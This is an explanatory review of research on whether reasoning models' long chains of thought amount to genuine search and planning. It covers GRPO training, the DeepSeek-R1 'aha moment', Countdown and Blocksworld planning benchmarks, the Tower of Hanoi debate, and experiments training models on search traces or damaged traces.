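# Whether long chain-of-thought reasoning implements genuine planning and search

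## Reasoning traces, search, and the two views of them

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long stretch of working before it answers. Like every language model, it produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. An ordinary chat model may show some intermediate steps, but it usually follows one line of reasoning to an answer and stops. A reasoning model's working, called its chain of thought or reasoning trace, can run to thousands of tokens as the model proposes approaches, checks them, drops them and starts again. OpenAI's o1 brought such models to wide attention in 2024, but OpenAI kept the traces private. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) describes DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, as the first highly capable reasoning model whose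 traces anyone could read.

Readers have disagreed ever since about what those traces show. Some think the model is searching for a solution, and that what it finds along the way decides its answer. Others think the model has learned to write like someone searching, and reaches its answer some other way. The difference matters to anyone who wants to know whether a model picks its actions for their consequences while it works on a task.

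### How training lengthens the traces

The usual method is reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, reports the procedure for a preliminary model, R1-Zero. The company started from a base model, which had learned only to continue text, and had it write 16 attempts at each question. An attempt earned reward for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning between the right markers. The content of the reasoning earned nothing. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then scored each attempt against the others in its group:

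Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of all r) / (standard deviation of all r)

where rᵢ is the reward of attempt i. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens in the right attempts a little more likely and the tokens in the wrong ones a little less. Suppose that attempts with a recheck in the middle come out right more often. Rechecking then becomes more common, though nobody asked for it.

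R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and its responses grew steadily longer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that part of the increase in length may come from the training algorithm, GRPO, rather than more thought. GRPO divides each attempt's contribution by the attempt's length, so a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets. When the researchers removed this division and a second normalising term, wrong answers stopped getting longer and longer.

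### The "aha moment"

The dispute began with one trace, which R1-Zero produced partway through training while working on an algebra problem. It had to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x for a > 1. The model squared both sides twice and reached a fourth-degree equation, then wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the original equation. DeepSeek-AI presented the passage as a sign that the model had learned to rethink without being shown how, and supported this with word counts. Ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake" and "check", became five to seven times as frequent during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

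This evidence is fairly thin. After its "aha" the model squares both sides, as it had the first time, and the printed excerpt ends before it reaches an answer. DeepSeek also doubled the maximum response length at about step 8,200, close to when the use of "wait" rose sharply, so some of the increase may be due to the longer limit. Liu and colleagues gave 500 mathematics questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero started, and found that its responses already contained "Aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero reflected more often, but reflection was not necessarily associated with higher accuracy.

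d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for such moments on a larger scale, in more than a million traces from Qwen and Llama models that they trained on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles. A second language model, acting as judge, found a change of strategy in about 6.3% of traces, and those traces were typically less accurate. That is a correlation, and a model may well change course mostly on problems that are already going badly. The models were also small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters against R1-Zero's 671 billion. Still, the researchers could make reconsidering pay. When they prompted a second try on the answers about which the model had been most uncertain, accuracy rose, by 8.4 percentage points on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems.

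### What counts as search

Search, in the sense that matters here, means generating candidate states or actions, evaluating them against a goal, and using the results to choose what to try next or what to do. The number game Countdown shows the parts. A player gets some numbers and a target, and must reach the target by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, using each number exactly once. Take the numbers 2, 3 and 5 and the target 10, an example from *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026). As a reasoning trace, the search might look like this:

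```
I have 2, 3, 5 and need 10.
Try 2 × 5 = 10. That leaves 3 and 10.
    3 + 10 = 13. No.
    10 − 3 = 7. No.
Go back to 2, 3, 5.
Try 2 × 3 = 6. That leaves 5 and 6.
    5 + 6 = 11. No.
    6 − 5 = 1. No.
Go back to 2, 3, 5.
Try 2 + 3 = 5. That leaves 5 and 5.
    5 + 5 = 10. Yes.
```

Each set of numbers still in play is a *state*. The states one operation away are its *successors*, and the comparison with 10 is the *goal test*. *Backtracking* is the return to 2, 3, 5 after a line has failed. *Depth* is the number of moves the search looks ahead, here two, and *breadth* is the number of alternatives it considers at one point, here three first moves. This search is depth-first, meaning it follows one first move to the end before trying another. A breadth-first search would list all the first moves before going deeper. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained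 a model on written-out searches of this kind. They also include an *evaluation*, or heuristic, which estimates how far a state is from the goal, and *pruning*, which discards unpromising states. For instance, the trace above skips 3 × 10 because 30 is far from the target.

In the puzzle, starting with 2 × 5 produces the target at once but leaves a 3 that the player still has to use. Judged only by how close they bring some number to 10, 2 × 5 looks like the best of the three first moves and 2 + 3 the worst. Looking one move further reverses the order. *Value backup* is the step that uses results from deep in the tree to evaluate the choice at its root, and without it looking ahead doesn't affect that choice. *Planning* means choosing present actions by working out what sequences of actions would lead to, so a system that lists future moves but ignores them when it chooses is not planning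 in this sense.

A person can see the answer when there are three numbers. With four, there are 6 pairs and 4 operations to choose from for the first move, 3 pairs and 4 operations for the second, and 4 operations for the last. Multiplying these gives 1,152 possible paths, the figure in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025).

### The search view and the pattern view

The search view holds that the exploration in a trace is a search whose results determine the answer. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025) gave an early statement of this view in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*. They argue that textbooks present finished proofs and omit the failed attempts behind them. The first line of a proof often makes sense only to someone who already knows the rest, so a model that has seen only finished proofs must produce in one pass what took a person many attempts. Long traces restore the missing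 exploration. The researchers think o1 and DeepSeek-R1 behave as one would expect if a single model had internalized a search procedure.

Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, worked out when such a search would pay. In their model of the process, each failed attempt ends with a reflection that picks out one step as wrong, and that step becomes less likely in later attempts. Its score falls from ℓ₀ to

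ℓ = ℓ₀ − ηn

where n is the number of times reflection has blamed the step and η is the strength of each correction. Suppose that a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.7. Independent attempts then succeed about once in 1,250 tries, and the odds worsen exponentially as solutions get longer. If reflection can find the *earliest* wrong step often enough, the number of tries grows only polynomially with length, because rejecting an early step rejects everything that follows from it. In the Countdown puzzle, rejecting 2 × 5 disposes of a whole branch, while rejecting 13 disposes of one ending. If reflection catches only late mistakes, retrying has no such advantage over starting afresh. These are theorems about an idealised procedure, and only experiments can show whether real models blame the right step. But they do imply that a trace full of attempts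 and criticisms can be worthless as search.

On the pattern view, the exploration is a learned style of text and the answer is produced in some other way. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that training rewards right answers without checking the trace, so it does not guarantee that the trace is valid. They cite experiments in which models trained on mazes paired with traces from other mazes did as well as models trained with the correct traces, or better. They accept that the extra text helps, but suggest that it works like an addition to the prompt. On this account, training finds a string of tokens that makes the right answer more likely, and the string need not mean anything to a human reader.

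They also reject the "aha moment", arguing that a person who says "aha" is reporting a change of mind, whereas when a model writes "aha", the only change is that it has one more token to read. This argument is weaker than it looks, because something in the model's activations made "aha" a likely next token, and that could be a recognition that the current line of reasoning has failed.

DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces offer some support for both views. Marjanović and colleagues found that the traces follow a steady form: the model restates the problem, works through it once, reconsiders several times and settles on an answer. Many of the reconsiderations repeat earlier work, which the researchers call rumination. In one trace, the model counts the ways to seat eight people at a round table with three of them together. It gets the correct answer, 720, on its first pass but is still reconsidering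 20 cycles later, having also arrived at 240 and 480. A search that stopped on reaching its goal would have ended at the first 720. However, a mathematics problem lacks the clear goal test that Countdown has, and a careful solver might want to check. The researchers add that DeepSeek filtered and hand-corrected some of R1's training data, which may explain the human-sounding habits.

Neither side disputes that the models work. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Kambhampati speaks of "wondrous times" when asked about OpenAI's 2026 solution of the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. How a trace looks doesn't settle whether the model is searching. A model that noticed that 2 + 3 + 5 is 10 when it read the Countdown puzzle could still write out two failed attempts first, because failures tend to come before success in its training texts.

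### Three questions

In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish whether a trace has the structure of search from whether that search drives the decision. It helps to split the second question into whether the text affects the answer at all and whether its content does, because text can affect an answer without its content doing so.

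A person or another model can determine whether a trace has the shape of search by reading it. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, used a language model to flag backtracking, checking and similar habits in traces. Wording can mislead, though. Late in its training on Countdown, one of their models stopped writing remarks such as "which is too high" and simply tried one combination after another.

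Experimenters can test whether the text affects the answer by deleting or changing the text and seeing whether the answer changes. Even if it does, that result is compatible with the pattern view. Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 experiment at New York University in which strings of dots served the same function as a readable chain of thought, although the dots don't explore anything.

*Do the consequences that the text explores affect the choice?* One could test this by changing the line "10 − 3 = 7. No." in the Countdown trace to "10 − 3 = 10. Yes." and letting the model continue. If its choice depends on the results in the trace, it should now answer with 2 × 5, unless it detects the bad arithmetic. If it already had the answer 2 + 3 + 5 before the exploration, it will give that answer regardless. The written exploration counts as planning only if its results affect the choice.

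The available tests bear on these questions unequally.

| Test | What it bears on |
|---|---|
| Scores on planning problems | None of the three directly, since a model can reach a right answer by any route |
| Tracing search-like text to its source in training | Where the shape comes from |
| Extracting a search tree from the trace and comparing it with the decision | The shape, and whether explored consequences affect the choice |
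| Removing or resampling steps | Whether the text affects the answer; also whether consequences matter, if the steps state them |
| Comparing backtracking with internal confidence | Whether a written change of mind matches a change inside the model |
| Looking for plans in the activations | Whether the model plans outside its text, which a no to all three questions would leave open |
| Measuring goal-directedness | Whether the model uses its abilities in pursuit of a goal, however it manages it |

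### Two senses of "consequentialist optimizer"

A consequentialist optimizer is a system that selects actions because it evaluates their consequences as serving an objective. The strict sense of the term comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Good results do not show that a system is an optimizer. The paper gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle without doing any search of its own, since the search was done by the person who designed it.

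The looser sense concerns only behaviour. A system qualifies if it reliably reaches a goal, even when something blocks the usual means and it has to use others. Without that last condition, the definition would be too easy to meet because, as Hubinger and colleagues observe, one can credit any object with some objective, even if it is only to behave exactly as it does.

Success at Countdown doesn't establish whether a system is an optimizer in the strict sense, because a table with the solution to every puzzle would hit the target each time without any search. A model that searched with a poor heuristic would be an optimizer in this sense even if it often missed. The distinction matters for safety because it bears on what a system does in unfamiliar circumstances. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learned to reach doors in mazes where every door was red. In a maze with blue doors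 and red objects, it might competently head for the red objects if its objective had been to reach red things.

If the answer to the third question is yes for a reasoning model, the model would come close to meeting the strict definition within that task. The search would be in the written text, and the objective (reach 10) would come from the prompt. If the answer is no, the model could still be optimizing, because a search could also run in its activations.

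### Who can see the traces

Most of the experiments use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw traces of their commercial models, and their summaries leave out intermediate steps, where the dead ends would be. For its unit distance proof, OpenAI released a summary of the chain of thought that two human experts had rewritten with another model's help, according to Quanta Magazine. Chen and colleagues ran a board-game tournament among 27 models but could analyse the full traces of only 14.

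Results from one open model may not hold for another. Marjanović and colleagues found that Qwen3 reasons much as DeepSeek-R1 does, while gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, follows a very different pattern. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the failures Apple researchers reported in 2025 came from a training quirk that models from GPT-5.5 onward do not have. Outsiders can test that claim by giving the newer models the same puzzles and checking the answers, but they cannot read the models' raw reasoning traces.

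## Testing whether models can solve planning problems

The most direct test is to give the model a planning problem and check whether the plan it returns works, which requires no access to a reasoning trace. Researchers usually write such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A domain file lists the possible actions, with the conditions each one requires and the changes it makes, and a task file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. In Blocksworld, the most familiar domain, the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. Suppose block C is on A, blocks A and B are on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Six actions are enough to build it. The right-hand column shows the same plan with every name replaced by a random string.

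```
(unstack c a)        (wq4 k9 p2)
(put-down c)         (zt1 k9)
(pick-up b)          (hb8 m5)
(stack b c)          (rv3 m5 k9)
(pick-up a)          (hb8 p2)
(stack a b)          (rv3 p2 m5)
```

A program called a validator executes the plan from the starting state and rejects it if an action breaks a rule or the plan doesn't reach the goal. The random strings replace familiar words like "unstack", which a model might rely on because Blocksworld has appeared in textbooks for decades. Classical planners, search programs built for these tasks, ignore the names, so their scores give a baseline for how hard the tasks are.

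### Frontier models against classical planners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, ran this test on models from three companies, and a later revision added Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks in each, 360 in all, so that the tasks could not have appeared in any model's training data. The largest Blocksworld task had 477 blocks. Each model got one attempt per task and no tools, and its prompt included two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. The planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task. They included LAMA, a common baseline in planning research, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which each won a track of the 2023 competition.

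| System | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The jump from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 is the largest in the table, and Corrêa and colleagues think training for reasoning is the likely cause. With random names, DeepSeek-R1 solved about 41% fewer tasks and GPT-5 about 26% fewer, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer.

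Gemini sometimes recognised a planning domain even when its names had been replaced with random ones. In its reasoning text, for example, it identified a task that involved pushing things around a grid as the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. It did this consistently in Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, and never in Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. With random names, its score fell by seven tasks in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the four domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the other four. If the model had been relying on memories of these domains, its score should have held up better in the four it recognised. These numbers are noisy because the model had only one attempt per task, and in Transport it did better with random names than with real ones. Google also withholds the raw traces, so the model may have recognised more than its visible reasoning shows.

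Several of the valid plans had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced one of 1,729 steps in Miconic, where an elevator has to deliver passengers to their floors. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning when the names were random, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. The extra reasoning probably helped the model solve the problems, but the model could have been using it to search or to keep track of what each random name meant.

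*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) points towards the second. The experiment renamed the properties and relations in Blocksworld a few at a time, which leaves the problem and its shortest plans unchanged. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40.0% with everything renamed. The language model attempted every task, and the extra failures came from badly formed actions and actions that the rules did not allow at that point. The strange names made the model worse at applying the rules, and a planner must apply them correctly for looking ahead to be useful.

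### The failures of earlier models

PlanBench, a set of planning tests from Subbarao Kambhampati's group, includes 600 Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks and plans of 2 to 16 steps. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati reported in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) that the best ordinary language model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.5% of them. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8%, according to a follow-up, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024). On Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same tasks with the names disguised, o1-preview solved 52.8%, while earlier models had solved only a few percent. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* concluded that o1's gains were "not general or robust", because they shrank on longer problems and on problems with no solution. Kambhampati takes such drops as a sign that models retrieve approximate matches from their training data.

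The drop has since become much smaller for some models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on four PlanBench sets without a planner's help. Gemini 3 Flash scored about 97% on Mystery Blocksworld and on a disguised logistics domain. GPT-5.4 scored 33% and 7% on the same two sets, but a setting such as how long it reasoned may have lowered its scores, since the smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 77% across all four sets. The grading was also somewhat noisy. GPT-5-mini judged the answers instead of a validator, and when it graded the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the scores varied by 6 to 10 percentage points.

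The best-known negative result came from Apple in June 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles whose difficulty could be increased in steps. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The models did well on small puzzles but got almost none right above a certain size, which was around eight disks for the Tower of Hanoi. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left.

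Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out. It still failed at about the same problem size. If a model fails equally with and without the algorithm, its trouble is carrying out a long procedure. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the model can search, contrary to a common reading of the paper.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Anthropic's model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) objected that the models were running into output limits. At about 10 tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit is reached at 12 or 13 disks. The collapse came well before that, so Lawsen argued that the models were cutting long answers short before reaching the limit. When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000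 tokens, though in only a few trials. But the recursive solution to the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so writing it requires recall more than planning.

Lawsen's other main objection was, correctly, that Apple had scored models as failing puzzles that have no solution. In Apple's River Crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle can't be solved for six or more pairs.

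In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They pointed out that the models already failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. In the Tower of Hanoi, the first wrong move usually came early. With eight disks, it came around move 40 of 255, so the models had not run out of output tokens.

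That answers the point about output limits, but a longer answer also gives a model more chances to make small errors. If a model gets each token right with probability p, it gets all T tokens of a list right with probability pᵀ. For eight disks, T is about 2,550, so the model succeeds 77% of the time if p is 0.9999 but only 8% of the time if p is 0.999. A tiny difference in reliability can therefore look like a collapse. Shojaee and colleagues tested part of this explanation by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable token, and it still collapsed at eight disks. This rules out random sampling as the main cause, but a model's most probable token can also be wrong.

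Two other groups had models answer in smaller steps. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro produce a few moves at a time, continuing from the position it had reached, but it still failed at around eight disks. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, had a model make single moves through a tool that returned the new position each time, but this did not raise the puzzle size at which it failed. As the puzzles grew, the model's moves became less like the best moves and also less like random ones. Su and colleagues suggest that the model tended towards a particular pattern of moves at each size, and succeeded when that pattern happened to be the solution.

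All of these experiments used 2025 models. Bubeck claimed in Quanta Magazine that models from GPT-5.5 onward no longer fail this way. This is plausible, because GPT-5 had already written a valid plan almost seven times as long as the eight-disk solution.

### Two planning abilities

A validator accepts or rejects a whole plan, so a score doesn't show which part of planning a model is bad at. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 1,040 smaller questions of eight kinds. Some ask which actions are possible now or what state an action leads to. Others ask whether a fact could ever become true (reachability), or which facts every successful plan must make true at some point (landmarks). The researchers tested open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters under three conditions: answering directly, reasoning first, and working inside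 an agent program that kept files of dead ends and states still to explore.

To find out how many abilities lay behind the answers, Huang and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

p = σ(θ − b)

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The version that best balanced fit against complexity had two abilities:

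p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Because the two probabilities multiply, being good at one ability can't make up for being bad at the other. A model with a 90% chance of getting the first part of a question right and a 20% chance on the second gets the whole question right 18% of the time. A version that added the abilities, so that one could compensate for the other, predicted the answers barely better than a single ability did.

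The researchers named each ability based on the questions that depended on it. The first, *operational reasoning*, is working out whether an action is allowed and what it changes. The second, *structural enumeration*, covers reachability and landmarks, and is closer to search because it requires surveying where the actions could lead. Larger models and models that reasoned before answering were better at operational reasoning, but hardly better at structural enumeration. The agent program didn't improve structural enumeration either, even though it had instructions to explore systematically. For these models, longer reasoning text seems to have made rule-following more accurate without widening exploration.

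Huang and colleagues then gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete and correct list of what was reachable, so that it didn't have to explore the problem itself. Its accuracy on reachability questions rose from 56.9% to 70.0%. A list altered to support a wrong answer lowered accuracy by about 23 points compared with no list. When the model had to write a program that would generate the list, accuracy was only 35.4%, mostly because it encoded the problem wrongly or enumerated it badly. The researchers conclude that the model can read an enumeration but can't produce one. The evidence for this is uneven, because the correct information did nothing for landmark questions and raised accuracy only from 6.9% to 10.0% on questions about which actions could ever become possible. These models are also far smaller than the ones that rival classical planners, and larger models may well be better at enumeration.

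### Recipes in place of search

A model can solve a planning problem without searching if it follows a fixed recipe. Corrêa and colleagues noticed that Gemini often solved Blocksworld tasks by moving every block to the table and then building the goal from the bottom up. This always works and takes at most four actions per block, or 1,908 for 477 blocks. The model never has to compare what different moves would lead to. In the three-block example above, the recipe and a search for the shortest plan both give the six actions listed, and the validator accepts them either way.

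Many standard domains have such recipes. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026), a language model wrote one general program for each of 13 domains. Ten of the programs solved their test tasks on the first attempt, and the other three did so after one correction. For seven domains, the model also wrote a proof that the program finds a plan whenever one exists, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. Someone who has such a program no longer needs to search for individual plans.

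Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores partly fit this explanation. In Spanner, a worker has to bring enough spanners to a gate to tighten its nuts, and picking up every spanner on the way is enough. Gemini solved all 45 tasks, and Scorpion Maidu solved 30. In Sokoban, boxes can be pushed but not pulled, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable, and no simple procedure works for every layout. Gemini solved 15 of these tasks, and Scorpion Maidu solved 22. But Gemini also failed nine Miconic tasks, even though delivering the passengers one at a time always works. With up to 470 passengers, it probably made a mistake somewhere in a very long plan. Failures, like successes, can therefore be weak evidence about whether a model searches.

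The River Crossing experiments more clearly separate the length of a solution from the difficulty of finding it. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable versions of the puzzle, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved those with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. With a boat that size, one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time, which takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs. The model did worst with only four or five pairs and a boat for three. Those solutions are much shorter, but few sequences of moves work, and the boat is too small for one pair to ferry another.

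Asking for the *shortest* plan might seem to close this loophole, since moving every block to the table often wastes moves. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, on Blocksworld tasks in which only certain goal blocks had to end up in a tower. If no stack contains more than one goal block, and the block at the base of the new tower already stands on the table, the shortest plan has

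C = 2 × (total number of blocks on top of goal blocks) + 2 × (number of goal blocks − 1)

actions. With three goal blocks under 4, 2 and 0 others, that is 2 × 6 + 2 × 2 = 16. Gemini found shortest plans for some tasks with more than 100 goal blocks, while LAMA ran into trouble at about 25. It also found them when the researchers disguised the towers as an abstract graph, though it began to fail earlier. But the formula exists because a recipe produces the shortest plan here too: uncover each goal block, then stack them.

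Bohnet and colleagues put two goal blocks in each stack, where uncovering one can affect the other. Gemini still solved about 58% of the tasks, but the share it solved with a shortest plan fell from 21% to 10%, and its valid plans were typically 25–35% longer than necessary. The researchers think it fell back on a less efficient way of clearing the stacks. A search that compared whole plans by length would have avoided many of the extra steps. This result is probably the best evidence in these test scores that the model was following a recipe.

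Unsolvable problems also test whether a model is doing more than following a recipe, because a recipe for building plans doesn't reveal when no plan exists. To be sure that none does, a solver has to exhaust the possibilities or find a reason why they all fail. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) included ten unsolvable problems among 50 described in ordinary language. The four models tested, among them the older Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, recognised the unsolvable ones in under 10% of attempts. They almost never called a solvable problem impossible, so they seem to have kept trying to write a plan as though one existed. The paper also cites an earlier result in which o1-preview recognised 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld tasks.

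Defenders of the search view can reply that a model must first find the recipe. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 134 tasks with random names in the four domains it never appeared to recognise, where it presumably had to work out an approach from the rules. It may have done this by trying out methods and judging where they would lead, even if it then produced the plan mechanically. A fixed recipe is also less useful against an opponent who can respond to it, and Chen and colleagues found that models search when playing the board game four-in-a-row, though less deeply than people.

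## Tracing search-like text to its source in training

A plan that passes a validator may come from a search or from a recipe, and the exploratory text before it doesn't show which. Researchers can learn more by controlling what a model trains on. Some have trained models on a real search procedure written out as text, while others have used text that looks like search but is disconnected from the problem. If models gain just as much from the second kind, then a model can produce search-like text, and even benefit from it, without searching.

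### Teaching models to search

In *Stream of Search*, Gandhi and colleagues trained a 250-million-parameter model from scratch on 500,000 attempts at Countdown puzzles with four starting numbers. Search programs generated the attempts using 12 depth-first and breadth-first strategies. The training text spelled out each state, each comparison with the target and each return to an earlier state. It left out the programs' estimates of how promising each state was, so the model could learn those only from which branches the programs explored.

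About 57% of the attempts reached the target. For comparison, the researchers trained a second model on the best solution to every puzzle, with no dead ends. The search-trained model solved 51.3% of new puzzles and the solution-trained model solved 25.7%, even though the second model's training data contained almost twice as many correct solutions.

The model used the written exploration to solve the puzzles. A puzzle counted as solved if the correct steps appeared somewhere in the trace, so the model had to reach the target in its own text. It also had to work out the result of every move, which the search programs do with ordinary code. It explored a state wrongly only 0.8% of the time and made about two arithmetic errors per trace. It didn't follow any one of the 12 strategies closely. After further training that rewarded correct answers, the models solved 36% of the previously unsolved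 puzzles, including some that none of the search programs could solve.

The comparison favours search in that the search-trained model could try many solutions within one trace, while the other model got a single try. Tian Qin and colleagues at Harvard removed that advantage in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*. They trained small models on depth-first searches or on solutions alone, then gave both the same amount of computation. The solution-trained model used its computation to make independent attempts, and succeeded if any of them was right. It beat the search-trained model in Countdown at every amount of computation tested, but the search-trained model did better in Sudoku.

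Qin and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the depth of the search tree. A hard Sudoku has about 60 empty cells, and one wrong digit makes the solution wrong. A model that fills each cell correctly 90% of the time would complete a board about once in 560 independent attempts. A Countdown puzzle with four numbers takes only three moves, so a model that gets each move right half the time would succeed once in eight attempts. Independent attempts also help only if the correct one can be identified, which is easy in these games but not in every problem.

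The backtracking model also reproduced weaknesses of the depth-first program. In Countdown it made more mistakes on the puzzles where the program had made more, and it didn't improve when the researchers enlarged it from 3 million to 144 million parameters. The solution-trained model solved most puzzles in fewer than ten attempts. When the researchers left one step of the search out of the training text, the backtracking model roughly matched the solution-trained model, so it could apparently look one move ahead without writing the move down.

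After reinforcement learning with GRPO, the backtracking model solved nearly 70% of the puzzles, while the depth-first program whose searches it had been trained on solved 57%. The model's pattern of mistakes also became less like the program's. GRPO used only puzzles that the model had already seen. These results are hard to explain if the model had learned only what the program's searches look like.

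### Learning when to turn back

Even a model trained on genuine searches can learn the wrong rule for when to backtrack. In Countdown, whether 5 and 5 can make 10 doesn't depend on which first moves have already failed. More generally, given a solver's current state, including which alternatives it has tried, the route it took there shouldn't affect whether it continues or backtracks.

In *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow this principle. They trained models with about 6 million parameters on records of a solver working on logic problems, graph colouring and other tasks. The model made the choices, and an ordinary program worked out what followed from them. Suppose the rules are that A and B can't both be true, and that if A and C are both true then B is true. If the model makes A true, the program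 makes B false. If the model then makes C true, the program exposes a contradiction, and the model only has to notice it and go back.

A small network that was given only the current state did this almost perfectly. The transformers, the type of network used in language models, were given the whole record of the search and made different decisions in identical states depending on what had come before. These differences disappeared when the researchers blocked access to earlier decisions.

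A reasoning trace also records its own past, and Phua and colleagues suggest that large language models may have the same weakness. Such a model might write "wait" because it has followed one line of reasoning for a long time, even if nothing is wrong with that line. In ordinary problems, though, the history often contains information that a description of the current state would omit. The idealised search that Wolf and colleagues analysed works only because each failure makes a particular step less likely later on. Using the history was a mistake in this experiment because the state already contained everything relevant.

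### Training on damaged traces

The pattern view predicts that a model could learn to reason from traces whose content is wrong. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. They trained it on 4,618 correct traces from the reasoning model QwQ, then repeated the training with traces they had damaged in various ways. Each model's score is its average over four mathematics tests.

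| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 54.2% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All reflective phrases, such as "wait", removed | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving the final solution | 49.5% |
| Unrelated steps inserted throughout | 44.5% |

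Training on wrong answers lowered the score by 3.2 points, and corrupting 70% of the digits lowered it by 4.3. These small drops may be partly noise, because removing 20% of the reflective phrases gave a lower score (62.3%) than removing half of them (65.9%), and two of the four tests have 40 questions or fewer.

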